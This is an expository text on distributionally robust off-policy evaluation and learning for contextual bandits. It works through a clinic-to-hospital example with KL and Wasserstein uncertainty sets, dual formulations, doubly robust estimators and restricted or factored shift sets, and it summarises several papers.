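The clinic's owners are now talking to a hospital that won't share its patient register. They have no rewards or contexts from it, no logs from similar sites and no trend to extend. They are only willing to assume that the hospital isn't too different from the clinic. If they set a numerical limit on that difference, an analyst can calculate a value that "treat everyone" won't fall below at any hospital within the limit.

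### Measuring the size of a shift

Blanchet and colleagues measure the difference between two environments with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb E_Q\Big[\log\frac{q}{p}\Big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of the shift. It takes the logarithm of how many times more common each case is in the target environment than in the logged data, and averages this over the target. It is 0 if the two environments are identical and infinite if the target can produce a case that has no chance of appearing in the logged data.

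Take the earlier hospital, with its 40/60 patient mix and the clinic's recovery rates. Its distance from the clinic is $0.4\ln(0.4/0.7)+0.6\ln(0.6/0.3)=0.192$.

The uncertainty set is the ball of all environments within a radius $\delta$ of the log, with contexts and rewards free to change together. The worst-case value is

$$V_\delta(\pi)=\inf_{Q:\,D(Q\|P)\le\delta}\ \mathbb E_Q[y],$$

where $y$ is the reward under the evaluated policy.

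For a yes-or-no outcome, we can find it almost by hand. The share of recoveries under "treat everyone" is 0.68 in the log. The environment closest to the log with a lower share $v$ makes all recoveries rarer by one common factor and all failures more common by another. The lowest share in the ball therefore solves

$$v\ln\frac{v}{0.68}+(1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{0.32}=\delta .$$

| Radius $\delta$ | Worst-case value of "treat everyone" |
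|---|---|
| 0 | 0.680 |
| 0.01 | 0.613 |
| 0.05 | 0.528 |
| 0.192 | 0.378 |
| 0.5 | 0.195 |
| 1.14 or more | 0 |

Even a very small radius $\delta$ lowers the worst-case value substantially. For small $\delta$, the drop is about $\sqrt{2\delta\times\text{variance of the reward}}$, and a square root rises steeply near zero. A radius as large as 1.14 allows an environment in which no patient recovers, so the bound is useless.

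The 40/60 hospital lies on the edge of the ball with radius 0.192. "Treat everyone" has a value of 0.56 at that hospital, but the guarantee for the ball is 0.378.

### From a search over environments to a search over one number

Rewards with many possible values need a more general method, because the ball contains infinitely many environments. Blanchet and colleagues use a duality result that replaces the search through the ball with a search for one positive number, $\alpha$.

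For a given $\alpha$, define a tilted environment $T$ in which each case is $e^{-y/\alpha}/W(\alpha)$ times as common as in the log, where

$$W(\alpha)=\mathbb E_P\big[e^{-y/\alpha}\big].$$

Low rewards become more common in $T$ and high rewards become rarer, and a smaller $\alpha$ makes this tilt stronger. Writing out the KL divergence between any environment $Q$ and $T$ gives

$$D(Q\,\|\,T)=D(Q\,\|\,P)+\frac{\mathbb E_Q[y]}{\alpha}+\log W(\alpha).$$

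A KL divergence can't be negative. For every $Q$ in the ball, it follows that

$$\mathbb E_Q[y]\;\ge\;-\alpha\log W(\alpha)-\alpha D(Q\,\|\,P)\;\ge\;-\alpha\log W(\alpha)-\alpha\delta .$$

Each $\alpha$ thus gives a lower bound on the policy's value anywhere in the ball, and the analyst wants the highest one. That bound is exact. If $T$ lies at a distance of exactly $\delta$ from the log, then choosing $Q=T$ turns both inequalities into equalities. The worst-case value is therefore

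$$V_\delta(\pi)=\max_{\alpha>0}\big\{-\alpha\log W(\alpha)-\alpha\delta\big\}.$$

The function in braces is concave, so a search cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. If the radius is so large that no tilt reaches it, the maximum is the limit as $\alpha$ goes to 0, which is the lowest possible reward. For the clinic, the best $\alpha$ is 0.798, where $W=0.514$. The formula gives $0.798\times(0.665-0.192)=0.378$, as before.

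### Why the worst case is so much worse than the hospital

It helps to imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the environment. The tilt describes the adversary's choice, which makes failures 1.95 times as common as in the log and recoveries 0.56 times as common, whatever the patient's group. Group B contains more failures, so it grows too:

| | Clinic | 40/60 hospital | Worst environment |
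|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group A | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Recovery rate in group A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Recovery rate in group B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Value of "treat everyone" | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.378 |

The value in the worst environment falls mostly because recovery rates are lower within each group. Its patient mix is closer to the clinic's than the hospital's mix is. The KL divergence between two joint distributions is the divergence between their context distributions plus the average divergence between their reward distributions given the context. In the worst environment, the patient mix contributes 0.031 to the divergence and the recovery rates contribute 0.161. At the hospital, the patient mix contributes all 0.192. If the adversary could change only the patient mix, the worst value in the ball would be 0.56.

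A ratio cap has the same problem. With $\kappa=2$, no combination of context and outcome may become more than twice as common as in the log. The hospital's shift satisfies this limit, since group B doubles from 30% to 60%. But the adversary can double the failures instead, from 32% to 64%, which gives a worst-case value of 0.36. This is also the average over the worst half of the outcomes in the log, known in finance as the conditional value at risk.

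### What the bound does and doesn't promise

If the target environment lies in the ball, the policy's value there is at least $V_\delta(\pi)$, but this isn't guaranteed for environments outside the ball. Suppose again that treated group B patients recover at a rate of 0.2 at the hospital. The hospital's distance from the clinic is then at least 0.247, which puts it outside the ball of radius 0.192. The true value of 0.44 still happens to exceed the bound of 0.378, but if a drug-resistant infection cut the value to 0.30, the bound would be too high. The ball would need a radius of at least 0.302 to cover such a drop.

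The value could be 0.378, 0.56 or 0.68 and still satisfy the bound. The method doesn't assign probabilities to these values, so the bound isn't a forecast either.

The worst-case value is also a poor guide to which policy will do best in the actual target environment. Suppose the clinic has a rival treatment under which 65% of patients recover in both groups. Its value is 0.65 at both the clinic and the 40/60 hospital. At that hospital it clearly beats "treat everyone", which has a value of 0.56 there. With a radius of 0.192, however, the rival's worst-case value is 0.345, below the 0.378 for "treat everyone". This ranking can mislead the owners because they will face only one real hospital, while the two worst-case values come from different hypothetical hospitals, each chosen to make one treatment do badly.

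This ranking was inevitable because, for yes-or-no outcomes, the worst-case value in a joint KL ball depends only on the policy's value in the log and on $\delta$, and a higher value in the log always gives a higher worst case. The analyst therefore gets the same ranking as from ordinary OPE, but with lower values. Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, repeat a related criticism from earlier work, that optimizing over a joint set can lead back to a non-robust solution when the loss has only two values.

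With other kinds of rewards, the ranking can change. If a policy's rewards are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its worst-case value is $\mu-\sigma\sqrt{2\delta}$. Suppose one ad earns an average of 1.00 per visitor with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another earns 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.1. At $\delta=0.1$, their worst-case values are 0.78 and 0.86, so the second ad ranks higher. Such a change isn't always justified, because the method treats noise in individual rewards as room for the environment to get worse, even though profits that vary a lot between visitors may have an average that varies little between markets.

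### Estimating the worst-case value from a log

The log contains rewards under the logging policy, so the analyst has to estimate $W(\alpha)$ with policy weights. Blanchet and colleagues use the self-normalized form

$$\hat W(\alpha)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e^{-y_i/\alpha}}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \hat V_\delta=\max_{\alpha>0}\big\{-\alpha\log\hat W(\alpha)-\alpha\delta\big\}.$$

Dividing by the sum of the weights matters more here than in ordinary OPE. Suppose treatment is assigned by a fair coin and 45 of 100 patients are treated, which could easily happen by chance. The policy weights then average 0.9 instead of 1. Without normalization, the objective gains a term $-\alpha\log0.9$, which has the same effect as reducing the radius by 0.105. At $\delta=0.1$, the effective radius would be negative and the objective would grow without limit as $\alpha$ increased. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust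 Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Kallus, Mao and colleagues, 2022) also shows that unnormalized weighting fails for this problem even when overlap holds.

To find the best $\alpha$, Blanchet and colleagues use Newton's method. The formulas become simple if we think of a tilted log, in which record $i$ has weight proportional to $w_i e^{-y_i/\alpha}$. Let $m_\alpha$ and $s_\alpha^2$ be the mean and variance of its rewards. Its KL distance from the policy-weighted log is $D_\alpha=-m_\alpha/\alpha-\log\hat W(\alpha)$. Writing $\varphi$ for the objective, the derivatives are

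$$\varphi'(\alpha)=D_\alpha-\delta,\qquad \varphi''(\alpha)=-\frac{s_\alpha^2}{\alpha^3},$$

and each step updates

$$\alpha\;\leftarrow\;\alpha-\frac{\varphi'(\alpha)}{\varphi''(\alpha)}=\alpha+\frac{\alpha^3\,(D_\alpha-\delta)}{s_\alpha^2}.$$

Each step increases $\alpha$, which weakens the tilt, if the tilted log is farther than $\delta$ from the original, and decreases $\alpha$ if it is closer. The steps stop when the distance equals $\delta$.

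For the clinic, starting at $\alpha=1$ gives 0.720, 0.788, 0.797 and then 0.798. From $\alpha=2$, the first step goes to about −3.3, where the formula makes no sense. The fast convergence that Blanchet and colleagues cite applies only if the starting point is close enough to the answer. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best $\alpha$ is never above $1/\delta$, so the analyst can also search between 0 and $1/\delta$ by repeatedly halving the interval.

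Blanchet and colleagues prove that the estimate has an approximately normal distribution in large samples, with an error that shrinks at the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate. For a policy that picks one definite action in each context, its variance is $\sigma^2/n$, with

$$\sigma^2=\frac{\alpha^2}{W(\alpha)^2}\;\mathbb E\bigg[\frac{\big(e^{-y/\alpha}-W(\alpha)\big)^2}{\pi_0(\pi(x)\mid x)}\bigg]$$

evaluated at the best $\alpha$. The theorem requires known logging probabilities, overlap, no unmeasured confounding and bounded rewards. It also requires that no possible reward be too unlikely in any context.

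The clinic's standard error is about 0.023, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.42 for the worst-case value. An analyst who wants a conservative estimate should report a lower confidence limit (about 0.34 if one-sided) instead of 0.378, because random error can push the estimated bound above the true one. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that $\delta$ is too small.

### Weighting in the wrong place

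It might seem equally good to multiply each reward by its weight first and then take the exponential. Blanchet and colleagues point out that an estimator by Faury and co-authors from 2020 is equivalent to this:

$$\max_{\alpha>0}\Big\{-\alpha\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{-w_i y_i/\alpha}\Big)-\alpha\delta\Big\}.$$

In ordinary OPE, the average of $w_iy_i$ is a good estimate. Here, the weight must multiply the exponential of the outcome, not the outcome inside it, because the exponential isn't linear. At the clinic, $w_iy_i$ is 2 for the 34% of records with a treated patient who recovered and 0 for all the others, including every untreated patient. Putting $w_iy_i$ inside the exponential treats these values as outcomes whose probabilities the adversary can change. With $\delta=0.192$, the estimate then converges to 0.158 instead of 0.378.

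The adversary in this version can reduce the number of treated patients in the log, although the logging policy is a known coin flip and is unrelated to the future environment. The limit is never above the correct worst-case value, so it remains a valid lower bound in large samples, but it is needlessly low, and more data won't fix this.

### When the logging probabilities are unknown

Doctors' records rarely contain the probability of each treatment, so the analyst usually has to estimate it. Kallus and colleagues explain that errors in the estimated probabilities pass directly into the self-normalized estimate, as they do with plain weighting in ordinary OPE.

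Suppose a model estimates the probability of treatment correctly in group A but as 0.25 instead of 0.5 in group B. Treated group B patients then get weight 4 instead of 2. The estimated recovery rate falls from 0.68 to 0.615, and the estimated worst-case value falls from 0.378 to 0.309.

The natural repair is a doubly robust estimate of $W(\alpha)$, but this needs a model of the average of $e^{-y/\alpha}$ given context and action. That average is different for every $\alpha$, so the analyst would have to fit infinitely many models. The localized estimator of Kallus and colleagues fits models only at an initial guess for $\alpha$:

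1. Estimate the logging probabilities, and use the self-normalized method on part of the data to get an initial value $\alpha_0$.
2. On other data, fit two regressions at $\alpha_0$. One, $\hat f_0(x,a)$, predicts $e^{-y/\alpha_0}$, and the other, $\hat f_1(x,a)$, predicts $y\,e^{-y/\alpha_0}$.
3. On the data left out of both steps, compute for $j=0$ and $j=1$
$$\hat W_j(\alpha)=\frac1n\sum_i\Big\{\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\hat f_j(x_i,a)+\hat w_i\big(y_i^{\,j}e^{-y_i/\alpha}-\hat f_j(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big\}.$$
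4. Find the $\hat\alpha$ at which $-\log\hat W_0-\hat W_1/(\alpha\hat W_0)=\delta$, and report $-\hat\alpha\log\hat W_0(\hat\alpha)-\hat\alpha\delta$.

The first three steps use cross-fitting, as described earlier. The equation in the last step is again the condition $D_\alpha=\delta$. The regressions stay fixed at $\alpha_0$ while $\alpha$ varies, and the weighted term corrects for the difference.

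In the example with the wrong probabilities for group B, correct regressions bring the estimate from 0.309 back to 0.377. It is still 0.001 too low because the wrong probabilities also affected the initial guess $\alpha_0$. So a correct outcome model fully compensates for wrong probabilities only if the initial guess is also right, a condition that ordinary OPE doesn't have. Running the procedure again from the new $\hat\alpha$ reduces the remaining error.

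The formal condition is that the error in the logging probabilities, multiplied by the sum of the errors in the regressions and in $\alpha_0$, shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$. It is enough for the errors in the probabilities to shrink somewhat faster than $n^{-1/4}$ and the regression errors to shrink at $n^{-1/4}$. The estimator then has the lowest variance possible in large samples, which the self-normalized estimator doesn't reach even with known probabilities. For the clinic, the standard error falls only from 0.0231 to 0.0222, because a patient's group explains little of the outcome.

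Kallus and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with two context features, five actions and normally distributed rewards, using boosted decision trees to estimate the probabilities and regressions. They repeated it 30 times for radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With enough data, the localized estimator had a lower mean squared error than the self-normalized one in every setting. With 10,000 or more records, it did about as well using estimated probabilities as the methods that used the true ones. It was less stable when a small log, unknown probabilities and a large radius were combined. In the slides for this work, *Doubly Robust Distributional Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Wang, Kallus and colleagues report up to a tenfold reduction in mean squared error for large logs and warn that the error may be higher for small ones.

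This is good evidence that the estimator finds the worst-case value accurately. The experiment had no real target environment, so it didn't test whether that value is useful for a real shift.

### Prices and other continuous actions

A shop that can charge any price between 5 and 30 dollars will almost never have charged exactly the price that a new policy picks. Nearly every policy weight would be 0. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing*, adapt the localized estimator by also using sales at nearby prices. A sale at price $p$ gets the weight

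$$\frac{1}{h\,\pi_0(p\mid x)}\,K\Big(\frac{p-\pi(x)}{h}\Big),$$

where $K$ is a bell-shaped function and the bandwidth $h$ determines which prices count as near.

A wide bandwidth uses more sales but mixes in sales at prices where customers behave differently. With $T$ sales and bandwidth $h$, the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{Th}$, so 10,000 sales and a bandwidth of 0.1 (on a price scale that ends at 1) give roughly the same accuracy as 1,000 sales at exactly the right price. The revenue from one customer drops to zero when the price exceeds what that customer would pay. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that the random part of customers' valuations has a smooth distribution, instead of assuming that revenue is smooth.

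In simulations with radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, their estimator had a lower error than a weighting method once the log was large enough. With fewer than 1,000 records, the estimator could be less stable, as in the experiments by Kallus and colleagues.

### Learning a policy is a different problem

The results so far concern the accuracy of the worst-case value estimated for a given policy. Other results concern choosing a policy, and they bound the regret, which here means how far the chosen policy's worst-case value falls short of the best worst-case value among the available policies. Regret is not a measure of how precisely the method has estimated the chosen policy's worst-case value.

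With a limited number of actions, Blanchet and colleagues and Kallus and colleagues both obtain a regret of order $n^{-1/2}$. Kallus and colleagues do so even when they estimate the logging probabilities. Learning has to compare many policies, each with its own best $\alpha$, so they can't fit their regressions at a single value of $\alpha$. Their learning method improved the worst-case value by only about 1% at $\delta=0.1$ and by less at larger radii, and its running time grew with the square of the number of records. They suggest trying both learning methods and using the localized estimator to compare the resulting policies.

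*Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) obtains a faster rate for choosing between treatment and no treatment by also assuming that few people have a treatment effect close to zero. The regret then shrinks at about $n^{-(1+m)/(2+m)}$, where a larger $m$ means fewer people have effects near zero. This rate is the usual $n^{-1/2}$ at $m=0$ and approaches $1/n$ for large $m$. Estimating a worst-case value in the obvious way can introduce a bias of order $n^{-1/2}$, which would cancel the gain, so Mandal's algorithm uses separate data to estimate the quantities that correspond to $\alpha$.

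The ball in that paper covers only changes in the mix of people, with treatment effects given the context held fixed. Mandal's experiment is designed to break this assumption. It simulates a job-training programme in which education increases the benefit of training in the counties used for learning and reduces it in the test counties. A version based on the conditional value at risk did much better than ordinary learning in test counties such as Alameda and Butte. This result is encouraging, but the theory can't explain it because the test counties lie outside every set it covers.

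For continuous prices, Xu and colleagues prove a regret of about $T^{-1/3}$ or $T^{-2/5}$, depending on how smooth the valuation distribution is. The earlier rate for robust learning with continuous actions was $T^{-1/4}$.

### Outcomes and contexts missing from the log

A KL ball around the logged data contains only distributions that change how often the logged cases occur. If a treatment cured all 30 patients who received it, the estimated worst-case value is 1 for every radius, because there are no failures to make more common. The ball also excludes any population that includes groups of patients missing from the log.

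Shen and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other:

$$D_W(P,Q)=\inf_\sigma\ \mathbb E_{(\xi,\zeta)\sim\sigma}\big[(\xi-\zeta)^2\big].$$

The infimum is over all plans $\sigma$ for moving $P$ to $Q$, and each unit of probability moved from $\xi$ to $\zeta$ adds the squared distance between them to the total. With recovery coded as 1 and failure as 0, moving a unit of probability from recovery to failure adds 1. A radius of 0.1 around the outcomes therefore allows the recovery rate to fall from 1 to 0.9, even though the log has no failures.

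For a shift in contexts, suppose the recovery rate falls by 0.01 with each year of age. A radius of 25 lets the adversary make every patient five years older, which lowers the policy's value by 0.05. Some of these patients may then be older than anyone in the log, and their recovery rate has to come from a model or outside knowledge.

Shen and colleagues also use the Wasserstein distance to distinguish populations that have the same KL divergence from the original. In their illustration, two patient populations both have a KL divergence of 0.21, but their Wasserstein distances are 2.07 and 1.42. The more distant one has fewer high-risk patients and is easier to treat, so a larger distance doesn't always mean a worse environment. The distance also depends on units, so with several features the analyst has to decide, for example, how many years of age count as much as ten points of blood pressure.

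Their method uses separate balls for contexts and outcomes. It first finds the worst average outcome for each context and action, then moves the contexts. Written for rewards (Shen and colleagues use costs, so their bounds are upper bounds), the second step is

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\Big[\min_{\zeta}\big(v(\zeta)+\lambda(x-\zeta)^2\big)\Big]-\lambda\,\epsilon\Big\}.$$

Here $v(\zeta)$ is the policy's value in context $\zeta$ after the first step, and $\epsilon$ is the radius for contexts. The method replaces each logged patient's context with the one that minimizes this value plus a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of squared distance from the original. The search is again over a single number, but it requires a minimization for every patient, so it is slower than the KL version. Shen and colleagues speed it up by replacing the exact optimum with a smooth approximation.

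They prove that the estimation error shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/2}$ and that their error bound doesn't depend on the radius. The theorem assumes a known, finite list of contexts and outcomes, and every context must have a positive probability in the logged environment. It therefore covers outcomes that never occurred in the log, but not contexts that could never have occurred in the logged environment. Handling such contexts is a main reason for using the Wasserstein distance.

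Their experiment used the International Stroke Trial, with 19,435 patients, and compared aspirin plus heparin with no treatment. To create a shift, they removed from the training data half of the patients who weren't fully conscious. For a policy that chooses at random, the upper bound on the average cost rose from 0.53 to 0.79 as the radius for contexts grew from 0.03 to 0.1. A KL method gave bounds from 0.30 to 0.74 for radii between 0.01 and 1. These figures don't show which method is better, because the two radii are in different units. KL can also handle this shift, since half of the patients who weren't fully conscious stayed in the training data.

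## Limiting which parts of the environment may change

The guarantee of 0.378 is low mostly because the joint ball lets recovery rates fall within each group, as well as letting the mix of patients change. The clinic's owners expect a different mix of patients at the new hospital, but they have no reason to think the treatment works worse there, so they could fairly object that the guarantee is too low.

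Singh and colleagues make this objection to joint sets in general. If every observable property of the environment may change, the worst case can be bad enough to rule out policies that would have worked. They also warn that guarding against many irrelevant shifts can hurt performance under the shifts that do occur. They propose asking an expert which variables might change and holding everything else fixed.

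### How many features shift in practice

Singh and colleagues tested whether real shifts are this limited by comparing pairs of environments in three datasets: census records from ten US states, loan records from before and after 2006, and medical records from eleven hospitals. In the loan data, 4 of the 28 features had shifted. A few pairs of states differed in every feature, but all the other pairs differed in only some.

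One method tests whether each feature's distribution, given all the other features, is the same in both environments. Suppose one hospital has older patients than another, and blood pressure rises with age in the same way at both. Average blood pressure differs between the hospitals, but the distribution of blood pressure at any given age doesn't. The test should therefore flag only age, while a comparison of averages would flag both features.

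These counts support the objection to joint sets, but they don't show that an expert can name the right features, because the test used data from both environments and the expert has to decide before seeing the second one. The test can also miss a small shift in a small sample. Even when the features are stable, people may respond to an action differently than they did before.

### Capping the shift in named variables

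In Singh and colleagues' method for one-step decisions, an expert lists the variables $Z$ that may shift, and the analyst chooses a cap $\kappa$. No value of $Z$ may become more than $\kappa$ times as common as it was in the log. The actions come from the evaluated policy, and everything else keeps its logged distribution given $Z$.

Policy weights come first. For each value $z$, the analyst needs the average reward that the evaluated policy would earn among people with that value:

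$$m(z)=\mathbb E_{\text{log}}\big[w(x,a)\,y\mid Z=z\big].$$

The worst-case shift makes the values of $Z$ with the lowest $m(Z)$ as common as the cap allows. The worst-case value is therefore the average of $m(Z)$ over the $1/\kappa$ of the population where $m(Z)$ is lowest.

In the clinic example, the expert names the patient's group as the variable whose distribution may change. The averages are 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B. With $\kappa=2$, the worst half of the population consists of all of group B (30% of patients) and another 20% of patients from group A. Its average is $(0.3\times0.4+0.2\times0.8)/0.5=0.56$, which equals the value at the 40/60 hospital, whereas a joint cap of 2 gave 0.36.

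When $Z$ has many values, a search over one number $\eta$ does the same job:

$$V_\kappa(\pi)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\kappa\,\mathbb E_{p(z)}\big[(\eta-m(Z))_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. (Singh and colleagues print the version for losses, which averages the upper tail instead of the lower one.) Every $\eta$ gives a valid lower bound. Since $m$ is never below $\eta-(\eta-m)_+$, its average in the target is at least $\eta$ minus the target average of $(\eta-m)_+$, and the cap limits that average to $\kappa$ times its value in the log. For the clinic, the best choice is $\eta=0.8$, which gives $0.8-2\times0.3\times0.4=0.56$.

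The analyst must average within each value of $Z$ before looking for the worst case. In 66% of the clinic's records, the product $w_iy_i$ is 0 because the patient was untreated or didn't recover. If the analyst applied the formula to these individual products, the worst half would consist entirely of zeros, and the bound would be 0. The adversary would be choosing who received treatment and who recovered, although the expert allowed only the patient mix to change.

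Averaging is easy with two groups but hard with a continuous variable such as age, because few patients share the same value. Singh and colleagues use a bound that Duchi and co-authors developed for prediction models. It assumes that $m(z)$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so the method can pool records with similar values of $Z$. The estimate is more pessimistic than the exact worst case, and the analyst has to choose $L$. With a large $L$, the method treats each record almost separately, which brings back the problem with individual outcomes, while an $L$ that is too small averages away real differences between people.

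### What the expert has to know

Naming a variable as one that may change is a stronger claim than it sounds. In the earlier paper *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021), an expert uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, to mark the variables whose own distribution may differ between environments. The method then assumes that there is no unmeasured confounding and that nothing else in the graph causes the marked variables.

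Age usually meets this last condition. If the hospital's patients are older, they will also have higher blood pressure, and reweighting the log by age shifts the distributions of both age and blood pressure.

Blood pressure doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the hospital's patients are as old as the clinic's but take a drug that lowers blood pressure. If the expert names blood pressure, reweighting the log toward low readings also gives more weight to young patients, because most low readings in the log come from them. The reweighted patients are then younger than the hospital's, so the estimated recovery rate may be too high.

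Each additional variable enlarges the uncertainty set. If the expert names every recorded feature, the set covers any covariate shift within the cap.

Mandal uses sets of this kind to learn whom to treat. One version allows only the proportions of $k$ predefined groups to shift. The statistical part of its regret bound is of order $\sqrt{k\log k/n}$, so using fewer groups also reduces the data needed. The objective is the benefit of the treatment decisions rather than the level of the outcomes, so the worst case is the population in which those decisions help least, though its patients may still do well overall.

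### Evidence from simulated and warfarin data

Singh and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people with two features, one of which took values near 10 or near −10. The shift changed how many people were in each cluster. The log had 2,000 records. They set the method's cap to 1.25 and specified which feature would shift. They then measured the squared difference between each estimate and the policy's true value in the changed environment.

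The plain average of the logged rewards did well when there was almost no shift. The restricted set did better under moderate shifts, and the joint set did best under large ones.

This pattern is weaker evidence about the methods than it seems, because all the estimates come from the log alone and stay the same as the shift grows. As the true value falls, it passes close to each estimate in turn, from the plain average, which is the highest, to the joint estimate, which is the lowest. Squared error also penalizes underestimates and overestimates equally, although only an overestimate breaks a guarantee. Under a large enough shift, the environment is outside the set, so the restricted bound is above the true value.

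The test also provides little evidence about the correction for the policy, because the logging and evaluated policies were nearly the same. This similarity helps explain why an average without policy weights could do well.

The study on real data used records of 5,528 patients who took warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and needs careful dosing. The reward was 1 if the policy chose the correct dose and 0 otherwise. The dataset includes each patient's correct dose, so the true value of any policy is known. Singh and colleagues fitted a dosing policy on separate data, then created a shift by removing patients whose race was recorded. This raised the share of patients of unknown race, for whom the policy was less accurate.

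The restricted method allowed only the distribution of race to change, and it had lower error than IPW or the joint method. The mean squared error was around 0.7 for the joint method and around 0.1 for the plain average.

The result favours the restricted set, but the joint cap alone can't produce an error as large as 0.7. With rewards of 0 or 1, a cap of 1.25 makes failures at most 1.25 times as common, which lowers the value by at most 0.25. If the true value lies between the bound and the value in the log, the squared error can't exceed about 0.06. The joint baseline may have produced the larger error by applying the cap to individual weighted rewards, as in the clinic calculation that gave 0. The comparison may therefore exaggerate how pessimistic a correctly computed joint set would have been.

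The researchers also created the shift in the same variable that they named for the method. The study shows what good advice is worth but not how often experts give it. (The same paper extends the method to sequences of decisions.)

### Separate limits for contexts and rewards

An analyst may expect a large change in the patient mix and a small one in how patients respond. Mu, Chandak and colleagues, in *Factored DRO* (2022), limit each change with its own KL radius, $\delta_x$ for contexts and $\delta_y$ for rewards. In their example, a campaign to raise voter turnout, a town's households may have changed since the last election, and so may the effect of a letter on each kind of household.

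The calculation has two layers, and both use the one-number search from the joint ball. The inner layer finds the worst average reward for each context and action:

$$\underline f(x,a)=\max_{\alpha>0}\Big\{-\alpha\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-y/\alpha}\mid x,a\big]-\alpha\delta_y\Big\}.$$

The outer layer treats these numbers as the rewards and finds the worst mix of contexts:

$$V(\pi)=\max_{\alpha>0}\Big\{-\alpha\log\mathbb E_{p(x)}\Big[e^{-\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\underline f(x,a)/\alpha}\Big]-\alpha\delta_x\Big\}.$$

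The inner numbers don't depend on the evaluated policy, so the analyst can compute them once and use them for every policy.

Suppose the clinic's owners allow the patient mix to shift as far as the hospital's 40/60 split ($\delta_x=0.192$) but recovery rates to change only slightly ($\delta_y=0.01$). The inner layer lowers the recovery rates to 0.742 in group A and 0.332 in group B. The outer layer then shifts the mix to 40/60, giving a worst-case value of 0.496. A joint ball with the same total radius of 0.202 gives only 0.370, because its adversary can use the whole radius on whichever changes lower the value most.

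If $\delta_x$ and $\delta_y$ add up to the joint radius, the factored set lies inside the joint ball, so its bound can't be lower than the joint bound. Splitting 0.192 equally gives a bound of 0.398. Splitting it as the joint adversary does, with 0.031 for the mix and 0.161 for the recovery rates, gives the joint bound of 0.378. Allowing 0.192 for each factor doubles the total radius and lowers the bound to 0.28.

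Mu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks at the rate $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, slightly slower than the usual $n^{-1/2}$. They assume bounded rewards, no unmeasured confounding and a known distribution of contexts. The logging policy must also give every action some minimum probability, and there must be finitely many contexts, each common enough to appear many times. The error bound loosens as the rarest context-action pair becomes rarer.

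Many logs contain continuous contexts, each of which appears only once. For such logs, the paper approximates $\mathbb E[e^{-y/\alpha}\mid x,a]$ by predicting the first five powers of the reward from the context and action, then combining the predictions. It doesn't claim the same convergence guarantee for this version, which it uses in all its experiments.

Those experiments tested learned policies, not the accuracy of value estimates. The difference matters because a changed patient mix affects a policy's value but doesn't always change which policy is best. If a policy is flexible enough to choose the best action in every context, the same choices remain best for any mix. The mix matters for learning when the policy is too simple to do this and has to serve some patients at the expense of others.

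Mu and colleagues tested the factored method on a simulation, a set of about 2,400 labelled scenes turned into a bandit problem, and a field experiment on voter turnout. For the voting data, they trained on about 44,000 people in one city and tested on about 12,000 in other cities, chosen because their populations were very different. The factored method learned better policies for the changed populations than three competitors, including the joint method. In the simulation, it did so with one fixed radius, while the competitors could use their best setting for each test population. It did slightly worse than ordinary learning when the population hardly changed.

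The rewards in these tests were binary, and for binary rewards a joint ball ranks policies exactly as ordinary OPE does. With continuous rewards, the joint method also learned good policies, though the factored method still did better. The contexts changed in most of the tests, and the researchers used this knowledge when they set the reward radius to 0.001. Both methods handled the change well in another test where only the rewards shifted.

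### Drifting rewards in a fixed population

To guard against concept drift alone, Wang and colleagues hold the contexts fixed and let the reward distribution move by up to $\delta$ in each context:

$$V_\delta(\pi)=\mathbb E_{p(x)}\Big[\inf_{D(Q_{y\mid x}\|P_{y\mid x})\le\delta}\mathbb E_{Q_{y\mid x}}[y]\Big],$$

where $y$ is again the reward under the evaluated policy. At the clinic, a radius of 0.192 lets the recovery rate fall from 0.8 to 0.523 in group A and from 0.4 to 0.120 in group B. The worst-case value is $0.7\times0.523+0.3\times0.120=0.402$.

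The joint ball needed a single $\alpha$, but here each context has its own. The best value is 0.773 in group A and 0.631 in group B. With continuous contexts, $\alpha$ becomes an unknown function of $x$. Wang and colleagues add a second function $\eta(x)$, which removes the logarithm from the earlier formula and leaves a loss for each record:

$$\ell(x,y)=\alpha(x)\,e^{-(y+\eta(x))/\alpha(x)-1}+\eta(x)+\alpha(x)\,\delta.$$

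The worst-case value is minus the smallest possible average of this loss. For a policy that picks one definite action in each context, the estimator works as follows:

1. On one part of the log, estimate the logging probabilities. On the same part, fit $\alpha(x)$ and $\eta(x)$ by minimizing the loss over records whose action matches the evaluated policy.
2. On another part, fit a model $\hat g(x)$ that predicts the loss from the context.
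3. On the remaining part, average $\hat g(x_i)$ plus the policy-weighted errors of that model, and reverse the sign.

The analyst rotates the parts and averages the results, as in ordinary cross-fitting.

The estimate is approximately normal with an error of order $n^{-1/2}$, even though the fitted functions converge more slowly. The errors in the logging probabilities and in $\hat g$ enter as a product, as in other doubly robust estimators. Errors in $\alpha$ and $\eta$ matter less because the average loss is flat near its minimum, so an error of 0.1 has an effect of order 0.01. These errors must still shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, even if the logging probabilities are accurate. A poor fit of $\alpha$ and $\eta$ lowers the bound but, apart from sampling error, doesn't make it invalid.

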